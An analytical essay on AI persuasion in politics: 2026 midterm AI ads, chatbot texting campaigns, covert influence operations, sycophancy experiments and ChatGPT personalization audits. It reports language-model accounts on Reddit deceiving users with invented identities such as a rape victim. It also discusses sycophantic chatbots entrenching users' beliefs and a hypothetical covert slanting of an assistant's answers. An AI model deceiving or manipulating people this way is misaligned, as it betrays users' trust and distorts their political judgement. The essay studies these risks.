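| Period of the count | AI advertisements found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 election cycle | | about $50,000 |
| To late May 2026 | 33 | at least $19.7 million |
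| To early September 2026 | at least 164 | just under $80 million |
| To 11 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million |
| To the last days before the vote on 3 November | close to 300 | over $187 million |

The May total is from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and the September total is from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figures are from IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026), and the last figures are from CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*.

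Republicans and allied groups sponsored 81% of the advertisements in the October count, and Democrats sponsored 12%. The Republican share of spending was 88% in that count and had passed 90% by the end. Only 27% of the advertisements in the October count included a notice to viewers that they were made with the help of AI.

The project calls its totals an undercount. Its directors said in Salon (2026) that they rely on press reports, searches for disclaimers, and student coders who look for signs of AI. This method catches a fake video of a Republican candidate driving a school bus full of undocumented immigrants more easily than a photograph with a slightly improved sky. If one party's consultants prefer obvious fakes and the other's prefer subtle retouching, the count will exaggerate the gap between the parties, though hardly enough to create a gap of this size.

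Even $187 million would put the AI share at about 1.7% of the total political advertising forecast for the 2026 cycle. The advertising tracker AdImpact had forecast a total of $10.8 billion, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Political Ad Spending Expected to Hit Nearly $11 Billion in 2026* (2025).

Strategists interviewed for NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought the advertisements had done little in an election that the Democrats won by a landslide. Abdul El-Sayed won his Senate race in Michigan, although one advertisement had shown him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11" and another had put him inside a Trojan horse. James Talarico won in Texas despite a fake video of him defacing a Bible with a crayon. Basil Smikle, a Democrat, said that many of the advertisements were too absurd to work. A programmer near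 Dallas remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but could not recall any details of what he had watched.

Other fakes did deceive people. In a poll of 1,000 registered voters cited by IBTimes UK, 43% said they had believed something in a political advertisement was real before learning that AI had made it. But people can believe a fake picture without changing how they vote.

All this is weaker evidence about AI persuasion than the sums suggest. In these advertisements, AI generated scenes that a film crew would otherwise have shot. One ad maker, Fred Davis, said that a scene which once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate. The finished advertisements still could not answer a viewer's objections, and their sponsors still had to pay for airtime.

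Campaigns may have gained more from tools that viewers never see. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican campaigns that test advertisements with AI to predict how voters will respond, which is faster and cheaper than polling. Some used MiroFish, a platform that forecasts public opinion with simulated people. Kokotajlo would have called such software an analyzer. The Wesleyan count misses an advertisement that a camera crew filmed and a campaign chose using simulations, because it looks like any other. It is still unclear whether the simulations predict real voters well enough to help.

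### From three million texts to a few hundred voters

Some campaigns did use chatbots that could converse with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how a campaign loads a language model with approved material, instructs it in how to engage voters and lets it text them. The model can hold thousands of conversations in a day, recording what people care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI", was one of the candidates who used this method.

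One firm, Vector Political, sent about 3 million texts, which led to about 35,000 conversations. Together with the laboratory results, these figures give a rough idea of how many voters such a programme could win.

| Step | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | Each goes to a different person | 3,000,000 |
| Conversations | As reported, about 1.2% of the texts | 35,000 |
| Changed voting intention | One in 25, as in the US election experiment | 1,400 |
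| Still changed a month later | One third, as in the same experiment | about 470 |

The one-in-25 figure comes from David Rand, a senior author of the election experiments, in Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Using it here assumes that a text exchange persuades as well as a conversation in a paid study, which is generous. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and that only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If only 15% of Vector Political's conversations were as thorough as those in the experiment, and the rest had no effect, the 1,400 would fall to 210.

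The calculation also assumes that every conversation aimed to persuade, although some campaigns mainly wanted to hear what voters cared about. It assumes that people who reply to a campaign's text are like paid survey participants, although many who reply may already support the candidate. It attributes every change of intention to the chatbot, although some people would have changed their minds anyway. It also counts intentions as votes, which Rand himself warned against.

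Some of the assumptions may be too cautious. About one in ten participants in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention, and using that rate would raise the estimate from 1,400 to 3,500. Voters may also be easier to persuade in smaller races, because they know less about a candidate for the state legislature than about Donald Trump.

If all 1,400 people lived in one state and switched from one leading candidate to the other, the margin would change by 2,800 votes. That would decide some state legislature elections, but in a Senate race with 4 million votes it is 0.07 percentage points. Sending more texts would help only up to a point, because a hundred times as many would exceed the number of adults in the country. Reply rates would presumably also fall once every campaign had such a program.

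Voters may also resent being contacted by a chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most studies force exposure on participants and then measure their attitudes, without measuring whether people consider such outreach legitimate. Someone who finds a chatbot's message improper may delete it or hold it against the candidate. The funnel leaves out any votes lost this way.

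### Covert operations

A foreign government or a hidden lobby can avoid that resentment by pretending to be ordinary people. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations that used its models. It rates the operations on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised. Category 1 operations stay within one community on one platform, category 2 operations spread to several platforms or several communities but not both, and category 6 operations provoke a policy response or violence.

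Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Two years of better models do not seem to have changed this much. Before the 2026 midterms, the network analysts at Graphika studied three China-linked groups of accounts on X, and CNA reports that most of the attention they received came from within their own circles. The Russian operation Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and more than 150,000 posts on X to target American, Israeli and French politics at once, and over 1,000 automated accounts boosted the posts. An operation linked to Iran had published about 100 articles under invented writers' names since July 2025, mostly about relations between Iran and the United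 States. American intelligence agencies judged the foreign efforts minimal overall.

Investigators may have missed the most effective operations. OpenAI can report only what it catches on its own systems, which excludes operations that run open models on their own computers. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some attempts might come to light much later and that people who have been targeted have a reason to keep quiet. But an operation that swayed many people would be hard to hide, so the successes most likely to escape notice are small ones, in private messaging groups or among a few influential people.

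The warning that has attracted the most attention is about more organised operations than these. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, which circulated in June 2025 and appeared in *Science* in 2026, describes groups of AI personas that would coordinate, join real communities, test messages continuously and create a false impression of agreement. If people lean towards what their neighbours seem to think, as in the conformity models, such a swarm would not need good arguments, and a hundred personas who seem to agree might sway people more than one skilled debater would.

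The paper is a forecast about tools that are becoming possible, and none of the operations CNA describes worked this way. Doppelgänger had many accounts, but they mainly amplified one another. A swarm would have to get real members of a community to accept its personas, which takes time and some skill. One group of academics has shown, in a study conducted without permission, that language models can do at least part of this.

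### The Reddit experiment

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite strangers to change their mind, and publicly acknowledge any comment that does. Researchers from Zurich used language models to post comments there without telling anyone. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their summary of the work, justifies the experiment by citing the danger that malicious actors could use generative AI to manipulate public opinion.

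Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users for changing people's minds. They also lied about who they were. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and another as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. After the forum's members found out, protests led the researchers to abandon the study. Reddit then authorised the moderators to release an archive of the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed how the accounts used invented identities, claims to authority and expressions of agreement.

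This is the best evidence that AI persuasion can work outside a survey. Nobody paid the forum's members or assigned them a chatbot, and they believed they were talking to people. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors' ratings put GPT-4o's arguments of the same kind at about the 78th percentile. Linch therefore suspects that ordinary experiments fail to bring out what a model can do. But one ranking is based on contractors' ratings and the other on users' public concessions, so the size of the gap means little.

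The forum is also unusual. Its members had asked strangers to try to change their minds, and they read long replies carefully, so the researchers did not have to work to get their attention. It is unclear how well the same comments would have done under a news article or in a group whose members all agree with one another.

### Whether laboratory results carry over

The main reason to doubt that the experimental results carry over to elections and influence campaigns is that attention is hard to get. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. Tadepalli adds that participants in experiments trust the AI by default and take the time to read long, dense paragraphs. He argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now.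 Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, weighs the same evidence and places AI somewhere between a median person and a median professional persuader. This estimate covers far more than text debates, including building relationships and starting ideologies, so it is consistent with AI beating the champions in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues.

All three writers made their case before Kalla published his results, which support it better than anything they could cite at the time. The elections and influence operations they relied on are suggestive but much weaker evidence.

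Tadepalli, for example, reasons that effective AI messages would have produced a late swing towards the Republicans, who bought most of the AI advertisements, and that pollsters would have missed part of it. The polls instead underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. But the advertisements had been running since the spring, so October polls would already have included most of their effect. The Republicans also outspent the Democrats on Senate advertising overall, by $267 million to $196 million from 28 September to 11 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026), yet few people would conclude from their defeat that advertising does not work.

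An effect of the likely size is too small to detect in an election result. If AI had made those advertisements twice as persuasive as ordinary ones, the benefit would have equalled another $187 million of ordinary advertising, in a year when campaigns were expected to spend $10.8 billion. The polls alone were wrong by several points, so nobody could detect such a benefit in the national result. The midterms do rule out an effect large enough for one party's AI advertisements to overcome a landslide.

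*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations had sizable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes. This weakens another common doubt, that people tell a survey one thing and do another. But the researchers arranged the conversations, so the objection about attention remains.

Linch replies to the doubters that experiments may understate what dishonest persuaders could do. A university ethics board will not normally let a chatbot pose as a rape victim, but someone trying to seize power would not seek its approval. The Reddit experiment makes this argument hard to dismiss, though the record of state operations weakens it. Russian and Iranian propagandists had no ethics board either, and they still found few readers. Lying about one's identity can win the trust of people who are already reading a post, but it does little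 to get people to open it.

A possible explanation for these results is that AI persuades people well once they are paying attention but is not much better than older methods at getting their attention. Paid participants and the members of r/ChangeMyView had agreed to consider an argument, unlike the voters who ignored 98% of a campaign's texts. If so, AI persuasion should matter most where people already choose to talk to an AI at length, as they do with an assistant or a companion.

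Kalla's experiment is so far the only long test of that prediction, and he found little effect. But the owner of a popular assistant could reach far more people than any texting campaign. If a chatbot covertly argued for one side of a policy to 100 million users, and moved them by the one percentage point Kalla measured, a million people would change their position. The estimate is too uncertain to rely on, and the true figure may be zero. An owner who tried this would also risk exposure, since the Princeton researchers needed only 160 users to detect a slant of about a tenth of a point in ChatGPT's answers. They found it because they asked about the candidates and policies in question, and an audit of other subjects would have missed it.

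## Entrenchment: whether AI makes factions harder to leave

Kokotajlo's third premise is that persuasion tools will entrench factions, making their members less likely to leave or revise their beliefs. Entrenchment differs from growth, because a faction can grow even if many of its new members soon leave. It also differs from extremity, since someone with mild opinions may vote for the same party all their life, while a student may join a revolutionary group and quit after a term.

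If a country is split evenly between two factions and 5% of each side switches to the other every year, neither side grows and the average member stays for 20 years. If both sides acquire tools that halve the departures, their sizes still don't change, but the average stay doubles to 40 years. The country also takes longer to undo its mistakes: if a false rumour suddenly drives many people from one side to the other, half of the imbalance disappears in about seven years at the old rate and about fourteen at the new one. If only one side has the tools, it grows until it holds two thirds of the population.

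Real factions were hard to leave long before chatbots. According to Barnes, about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. That is less than 1% a year, so the effect of a tool that halved the rate would still be difficult to detect. Ten-minute experiments cannot measure departures, so researchers measure extremity, certainty or feelings about the parties instead. Certainty is probably the closest substitute, because people who are sure they are right have little reason to consider alternatives.

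### Fewer ideologies or stickier ones

Kokotajlo compared the spread of ideas to a biological ecosystem. Some ideas survive only in a niche, some are dying out, and many hold their ground until the climate changes. In this comparison, persuasion tools would change the climate. He expected ideologies to use them both to fortify their members against rivals and to win new members. Large ideologies would have more money and data to build tools, and the tools would improve with use, so he predicted a rapid shift to fewer and stronger ideologies.

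He thought the survivors might also be more uniform, because whoever controlled the tools could standardise the message and prevent schisms. A community's chat logs and emails would become valuable, since the community could use them to strengthen loyalty and a rival who obtained them could use them to weaken it. The prediction about schisms is the weakest part of the analogy, because a breakaway preacher can also use a chatbot, and a small sect may gain more from cheap propaganda than a church that already has thousands of clergy.

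One reader objected that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave. This is the case in which both sides have AI persuasion tools. The reader cited the Covid pandemic, when some people refused vaccines and masks partly because they did not trust public health advice. At the extreme, such groups might stop making moral progress. Kokotajlo conceded the point.

Another reader doubted that the problem had much to do with AI, because some values have always been easier to spread than others and education also makes people better at arguing. In the reader's view, the important factor is how persuasive ability compares with the other abilities that shape the future. Kokotajlo replied that ideas need time to adapt to a new environment, and that technology may now be changing the environment faster than ideas can adapt.

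He expected some people to entrench themselves on purpose. Many might use a machine to become more faithful to an ideology they already hold, though hardly anyone would ask one to convert them to something absurd. Since even great philosophers were wrong about some things, nearly everyone who entrenched themselves this way would also reinforce some errors.

### How better copying favours aggressive ideologies

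In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes adds a mechanism that works across generations. Ideologies that urge followers to convert others and to keep their children in the ideology tend to grow, but this selection is currently weak. Children depart from what their parents taught them, converts misunderstand the doctrine, and ideas that conflict too obviously with reality lose followers. Highly persuasive AI could remove many of these obstacles, so an ideology's success would depend less on whether it is true.

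Faithful copying matters because selection can only build on traits that survive. To use invented figures, if each generation has a 70% chance of passing on a doctrine unchanged, the chance that it is still intact after five generations is about 17%. With a 95% chance per generation, it is about 77%. A teaching that helps an ideology spread, such as a duty to avoid unbelievers, would keep helping for much longer in the second case.

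Barnes also expected fear to play a part. People who believe that a rival's AI could manipulate them or their children have a reason to allow only sources that share their ideology. In the worst case, this leads to isolated communities that can no longer cooperate, or to a stable authoritarian state. She took surveys from 2016 as a sign that people might want such protection. About a quarter of people in Britain and 40% in the United States said they would be unhappy if their child married someone from the other party. An AI tutor might give such parents far more precise control over their children's lessons than choosing a school does.

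This fear could entrench people even if the rival's AI weren't persuasive, as long as they believed it was. Leaders of an echo chamber already warn their followers that outsiders will lie, and they could easily add "their chatbot will brainwash you". Selection between ideologies, however, takes generations, and the public has had capable chatbots for only a few years. So far researchers can test only the faster ways AI might entrench people: sycophancy, personalisation, and each faction's choice of its own assistant.

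### What agreeable chatbots do to opinions

Barnes had warned that assistants trained on customer ratings could lock in their users' existing beliefs. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, some with a version instructed to question them, and some with the ordinary model. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats.

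The agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable one had the opposite effect. The second experiment, which used GPT-5, had the same results on abortion, immigration and healthcare. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought the disagreeable ones were highly biased. If this holds outside the laboratory, people will be least suspicious of the chatbots that most confirm their views.

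A third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation. The facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. A chatbot that never complimented its users could therefore still entrench them by repeatedly choosing facts that suited their views.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that Rathje's team found no change in political attitudes after conversations with standard chatbots. In their own experiment, an ordinary, measurably sycophantic chatbot brought people closer together. The experiment had 1,500 participants and covered 30 kinds of decision, including investing, sharing money with a stranger and supporting a public policy. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or did not, and then chose.

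The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it, and its tone was agreeable and flattering in all 30 tasks. Yet the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with the group that had no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the gap to grow. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the narrowing to the chatbot still mentioning considerations that people had overlooked. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used it became more accurate.

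A more sycophantic version cancelled most of this benefit but still did not push people further apart than having no chat at all. Users also found it less useful and less enjoyable. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots, but their participants were choosing between a chatbot that validated them and one that challenged them. Both results could hold if people like some agreement but don't want ever more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and that sycophancy showed no clear trend over time.

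Preferring a safe investment is very different from belonging to a party, partly because changing a portfolio doesn't put friendships at risk. The experiment also found that people who used the ordinary chatbot became more confident, by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations, that they had made the best decision. Greater confidence is welcome when the decision has improved, but the result also means that a chatbot can make people both more moderate and more certain, and entrenchment has more to do with certainty than with how extreme a view is.

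Other experiments suggest that confidence is the main danger. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) uses a puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers and tend to test only examples that fit their first guess. An unmodified chatbot inflated their confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied personal quarrels in experiments with 2,405 people. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. Conlon and Schwardmann object that the study compared the sycophantic AI with one designed to be the opposite, so it doesn't show how people would have felt without any AI.

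United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model in which even a perfectly rational user may be at risk. The user proposes a hunch, the chatbot affirms it, the user returns with a bolder version, and the cycle repeats until the user is certain. This could happen if, for example, someone who is 60% sure of a claim takes the chatbot for an independent source that is right 80% of the time. Each agreement multiplies the odds by four, so after five agreements the user is 99.9% sure. If the chatbot would have agreed whatever the user believed, its answers contained no information, and the user should still be only 60% sure.

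### What ChatGPT told Democrats and Republicans

Sycophancy is a response to what a user says in a conversation, but ChatGPT's memory can affect its answers even when the question reveals nothing about the user. Before the 2026 midterms, Princeton CITP found that memory shifted answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (0.11 for Democrats and 0.08 for Republicans), though the Republican shift on its own could be due to chance. Together, the shifts moved the answers the two groups received 0.19 standard deviations further apart.

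Individual answers varied a lot around the average, much of it at random. With memory on, an answer was at least one point closer to the user's party on the seven-point scale 19% of the time, and at least one point further away 14% of the time. Answers to Democrats shifted most on voting advice, and answers to Republicans shifted most on local news, such as what had happened at a rally. For Democratic users, turning memory on also reduced the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first from 56% to 48%, a measure that did not depend on the AI judges.

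When Princeton CITP repeated the audit with 167 users about a week after the election, the lean towards the user's party was 0.08 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop from the first audit is so small that it could easily be chance, so the second audit is better read as a slightly uncertain confirmation of the first than as a failure to replicate it.

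ChatGPT did become more likely to pick a candidate after the vote. When asked whom a user should have voted for, given a priority such as the cost of childcare, it named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, compared with 2 of 576 before the vote. Most of its choices were Democrats. It made 17 of them with memory on and 17 with memory off, so the recommendations were not tailored to users' views.

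Democrats and Republicans who asked ChatGPT about the election got nearly the same answers. The slant that all users shared was much larger than the part that depended on who was asking. The gap of 0.19 standard deviations is about a sixth of a point on the judges' scale, while the average answer to news questions that the researchers asked in both audits leaned about nine tenths of a point towards the Democrats. The judges are language models and may misplace the neutral point on the scale, but that error would affect both groups' answers alike.

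The audits could miss personalisation that develops in longer conversations. The researchers wrote neutral questions, while real users often reveal their opinions in how they ask. *AI Pandering*, which used simulated users with assigned political views, found that chatbots adjusted their agreement, their facts and even their choice of news sources to the ideology they inferred. The Princeton researchers saw no shift in the political leaning of the sites ChatGPT cited, perhaps because their users' histories gave weaker clues than a simulated partisan does. Those clues may accumulate, as ChatGPT reported earlier conversations about politics, elections or government for 41% of participants in the first audit and 50% in the second.

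### Chatbots that weaken party loyalty

Persuasion aimed at a rival faction's members can loosen the faction's hold on them. In the British experiments with 76,977 people, the most persuasive combination of methods would have moved initial opponents about two thirds further than the average participant. Part of the difference arises because someone who already agrees at 90 out of 100 can move up by only 10 points, but opponents' existing opinions did not make them immune to persuasion.

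Chatbots can also change how people feel about their opponents without changing their opinions. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had American partisans talk to a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. In one of their five studies, Democrats who discussed environmental policy with a simulated Republican rated Republicans at 29 on the 0 to 100 thermometer. Democrats who had instead debated cats versus dogs with a chatbot, or played a video game, rated them at 17.

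The conversations seem to have worked mainly by correcting mistaken beliefs. Democrats had greatly underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying environmentally friendly products. The simulated Republican was more extreme than real ones, but closer to them than the Democrats' guesses were. A Democrat who already knew what Republicans think might have learned something false from the simulation.

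People also showed less of the fear that Barnes's argument predicts. The researchers asked participants how many minutes they would spend thinking about their own death to avoid a three-minute talk with the other side. The average was 9.7 minutes to avoid a human and 5.1 to avoid an AI. In another study, 67% of those who had talked to a simulated opponent then chose to talk to a real one rather than do the death exercise, compared with 61% of the control group.

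In the follow-up study, the added warmth fell from 0.46 standard deviations straight after the conversation to 0.05 a week later, and that remaining effect could be due to chance.

Warmth towards opponents is only indirectly related to leaving one's own side. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing loyalty. Each of its 1,983 participants talked to a chatbot that claimed to belong to one of the two parties and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue the participant had chosen. Compared with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed with them, one from the other party that agreed reduced affective polarisation by 5.3 points, mostly by making people warmer towards that party. One from their own party that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly by making them cooler towards their own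 party.

Participants' own opinions on the issue hardly changed. The only effect that remained after at least a month was that people who had met disagreement from their own side saw a larger distance between their views and their party's. This is probably the most relevant result for entrenchment, because people can more easily revise a belief, or leave, when they know that others on their side have doubts. It also suggests why a faction that controlled a chatbot would make it agree with its members. Participants found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying, so a company that trains on customer ratings might also make its chatbot agree with users.

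Researchers instructed all of these chatbots to play a specific role. The studies show that a chatbot can reduce hostility, but Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is better evidence of what an ordinary assistant does.

### Why a shared assistant might pull factions together

Some writers expect chatbots to reverse the damage they attribute to social media. Hvylya reports that the journalist Dylan Matthews has called language models an "epistemically converging" technology because they bring people's views of reality closer together. The philosopher Dan Williams calls them "technocratising". In a passage quoted in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026), he argues that social media gave power to the public's beliefs and tastes, while language models shift influence back towards experts.

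In March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* grouped TikTok with the printing press, because both let more people publish, and chatbots with radio and television, which only a few organisations could afford to run. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) reproduces an excerpt containing this comparison. One Language Log reader objected that American radio had served niche audiences well because it was cheap.

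The reason a shared assistant might narrow political divisions is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a conversation moves people a fraction k of the way from their own view to the assistant's answer. Then

new gap between factions = (1 − k) × old gap + k × gap between the answers they get.

If everyone gets the same answers, the last term is zero and the factions move closer together, whatever position the assistant takes. The table uses invented numbers on a 0 to 100 scale. Democrats start at 30 and Republicans at 70, a gap of 40, and k is 0.2.

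| Assistants | Answers to Democrats | Answers to Republicans | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant, same answers for all | 45 | 45 | 32 |
| One assistant, slightly tailored answers | 42.5 | 47.5 | 33 |
| Two moderately partisan assistants | 40 | 60 | 36 |
| Assistants that repeat the user's view | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Two assistants more extreme than their users | 10 | 90 | 48 |

Slight tailoring, of the kind the Princeton audits found, hardly weakens chatbots' tendency to bring factions closer together. Even partisan chatbots narrow the gap if their answers are closer together than their users' views. The gap widens only when the answers are further apart than those views, as happens when a chatbot picks the strongest facts for the user's side and leaves out the rest.

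Burn-Murdoch found that every major chatbot nudged people away from the most extreme positions, according to the excerpt in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left, and Grok towards the centre-right. He says this held even when the chatbots knew the user's politics.

James Rosen-Birch criticised Burn-Murdoch's analysis in UnHerd (2026). The users in the analysis were simulated by language models. To calculate how far their opinions moved, Burn-Murdoch gave their starting opinion a weight of 80% and the chatbot's reply 20%, but Rosen-Birch found no support for these weights in the study cited. This criticism is fair, because with fixed weights a hardliner moves towards the centre whenever the chatbot's reply is more moderate than the hardliner's opinion. The calculation therefore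 assumes the persuasion it is supposed to demonstrate. Rosen-Birch's complaint that the analysis ignores sycophancy is less fair, since Burn-Murdoch says he allowed for it. The analysis is useful evidence of where chatbots' replies stand, but it doesn't show how many people they convince.

People can also agree on a position that is wrong or extreme. Kaufman, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) compared 31 language models with legislators, judges and a representative sample of American voters. The models leaned only slightly overall because their extreme views on particular topics cancelled out. In an experiment, the models influenced users' politics even when the users only wanted information. A shared assistant of this kind would lead Democrats and Republicans to the same position on each topic, and some of those positions would be far from the centre. If one were wrong, both factions would make the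 same mistake, and Condorcet's majority is unreliable when voters share an influence in this way.

### Grok, Grokipedia and the choice of an assistant

A shared assistant can bring factions together only while both trust it. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT mostly gave left-leaning arguments on controversial questions, while Gemini offered both sides. A conservative who notices a lean may stop listening. In the example above, if Republicans ignored an assistant that stood at 45, Democrats would still move to 33, but the gap would shrink only to 37. If the assistant stood at 20 and only Democrats listened, the gap would grow to 42.

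Dissatisfied users can also go elsewhere. Elon Musk's company xAI offers Grok as an alternative to chatbots that he considers politically biased, and in October 2025 it launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok to compete with Wikipedia. A rival encyclopedia could divide people more deeply than a rival chatbot, because people use encyclopedias to settle disagreements about facts such as dates, and this works only if both sides accept the same one.

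Grok is a less clear example of a partisan assistant than its reputation suggests. Burn-Murdoch found that it pulled conservative hardliners towards the centre. Rosen-Birch thinks "centre-right" is a strange label for a model that once called itself "MechaHitler". Both can be right, because an assistant may give moderate answers to most policy questions and occasionally produce something vile. A company can also change its chatbot's behaviour overnight, so a measurement from March 2026 is weak evidence about the next version.

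Partisans differ in which assistants they use, and Burn-Murdoch adjusted his results for this. But the difference is weak evidence that they choose for factional reasons. People pick an assistant because of its price, because their employer pays for it, or because it came with their phone. To show entrenchment, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and find that they switched to an assistant closer to their politics and then became less likely to change their minds. Data from a single point in time cannot distinguish this from the simpler possibility that people who were already firm in their views chose Grok.

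### Two forecasts for 2026

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, written in late 2021, Barnes described pessimistic, central and optimistic scenarios. Those set five years ahead can now be compared with the present, which has elements of all three.

| Scenario | What Barnes imagined | What happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Bots are very hard to tell from people, and states can easily fake a majority opinion online | Chatbots passed as people on Reddit, but the foreign operations exposed before the midterms found few readers |
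| Central | Assistants learn to argue well for the user's position and to caricature the other side | Chatbots favour the user's side, but still mention enough of the other to bring people closer together |
| Central | Western governments make assistants pass on official guidance about voting | OpenAI built in a source compiled with election officials, and 78% of ChatGPT's voting-advice answers cited it before the vote |
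| Optimistic | Researchers work on better answers more than on persuasion, and assistants are obviously limited | ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and AI had beaten champion debaters in text |

The optimistic scenario came closest on propaganda and the central one on sycophancy. In all three, Barnes underestimated how capable assistants would be. That makes the small measured effects on politics more surprising, because she expected influence to grow with capability and use. But the three scenarios cover such a wide range that they were almost certain to contain something true, so they are a poor test of her judgement. They also differ sharply on the use of romantic companions, which experiments with general assistants don't test. In the pessimistic scenario, 30% of young single people use them regularly, while in the optimistic one about 5% of the population does.

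*What 2026 looks like*, which Kokotajlo posted in August 2021, describes a single possible future. AI assistants become common in 2026, as they have. In the scenario, the internet is also divided into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Most people stay mainly in one territory and adopt the opinions promoted there. A few very large filter bubbles replace many small ones, partly because the models used to censor and persuade are expensive, so small companies use big companies' models and take on their politics too. A Christian coalition builds its own email, social network and news service, but its technology is years behind.

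Kokotajlo's prediction of a split within the West is the one that can be tested, because China and Russia already controlled much of what their citizens saw online in 2021. X's algorithm now promotes conservative posts, and X's owner also has a chatbot and an encyclopedia, which looks like the beginning of a right-wing territory. But Kokotajlo expected the right's territory to be technically backward, and this one is not. Its chatbot also seems to make the most conservative users more moderate. AI assistants have not divided along the lines he predicted either. On Burn-Murdoch's measure, a Chinese model pulls people in the same direction as ChatGPT, and about as strongly.

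## Unequal persuasion: money, data and control of the models

A faction that starts out larger can raise more money and collect more data on what changes people's minds. If it uses both to build better persuasion tools, it will win more members, who bring in still more money and data. Kokotajlo's fourth premise, that richer actors with more data gain most, relies on this loop. The loop is older than AI, since churches and parties have long spent donations on preachers and canvassers. Yet small movements have sometimes outgrown rich ones, so the outcome depends on how many more members a faction gains from its extra resources.

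Economists have a simple formula for contests of this kind. If one side spends x and the other spends y, the first side wins

share = x^r / (x^r + y^r),

where r measures how decisive spending is. At r = 0 money makes no difference and each side gets half. Suppose one faction spends 60 and its rival 40, and what each can spend in the next round is proportional to the share it has just won. The table shows the richer faction's share.

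| r | At the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

The richer faction's lead keeps growing only if r is above 1. Below 1, the poorer faction catches up, although the richer one still wins more people in every round. The later rounds assume that everyone can be won over each time, but most members stay in their faction, which slows movement in either direction. They also assume that all members are equally valuable, but one billionaire may give more money than a million ordinary supporters combined. Nobody has measured r for political persuasion, so the formula only shows what would have to be true for the premise to hold.

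If AI makes each side's money buy ten times as much persuasion, x and y both grow tenfold and the shares stay the same. AI increases inequality only if it raises r or gives one side something the other cannot get.

### Money

Cheaper production tends to help the poorer side, because both sides have to pay for production before they can reach anyone. Suppose one campaign has $6 million, its rival has $4 million, and each films a scene for $2 million. They have $4 million and $2 million left for airtime, so the richer campaign buys two thirds of it. If AI cuts the price of the scene to $200,000, the saving the ad maker Fred Davis described, they have $5.8 million and $3.8 million left, and the richer campaign's share falls to about 60%. A candidate with $1 million, who could not have filmed the scene before, can now afford it.

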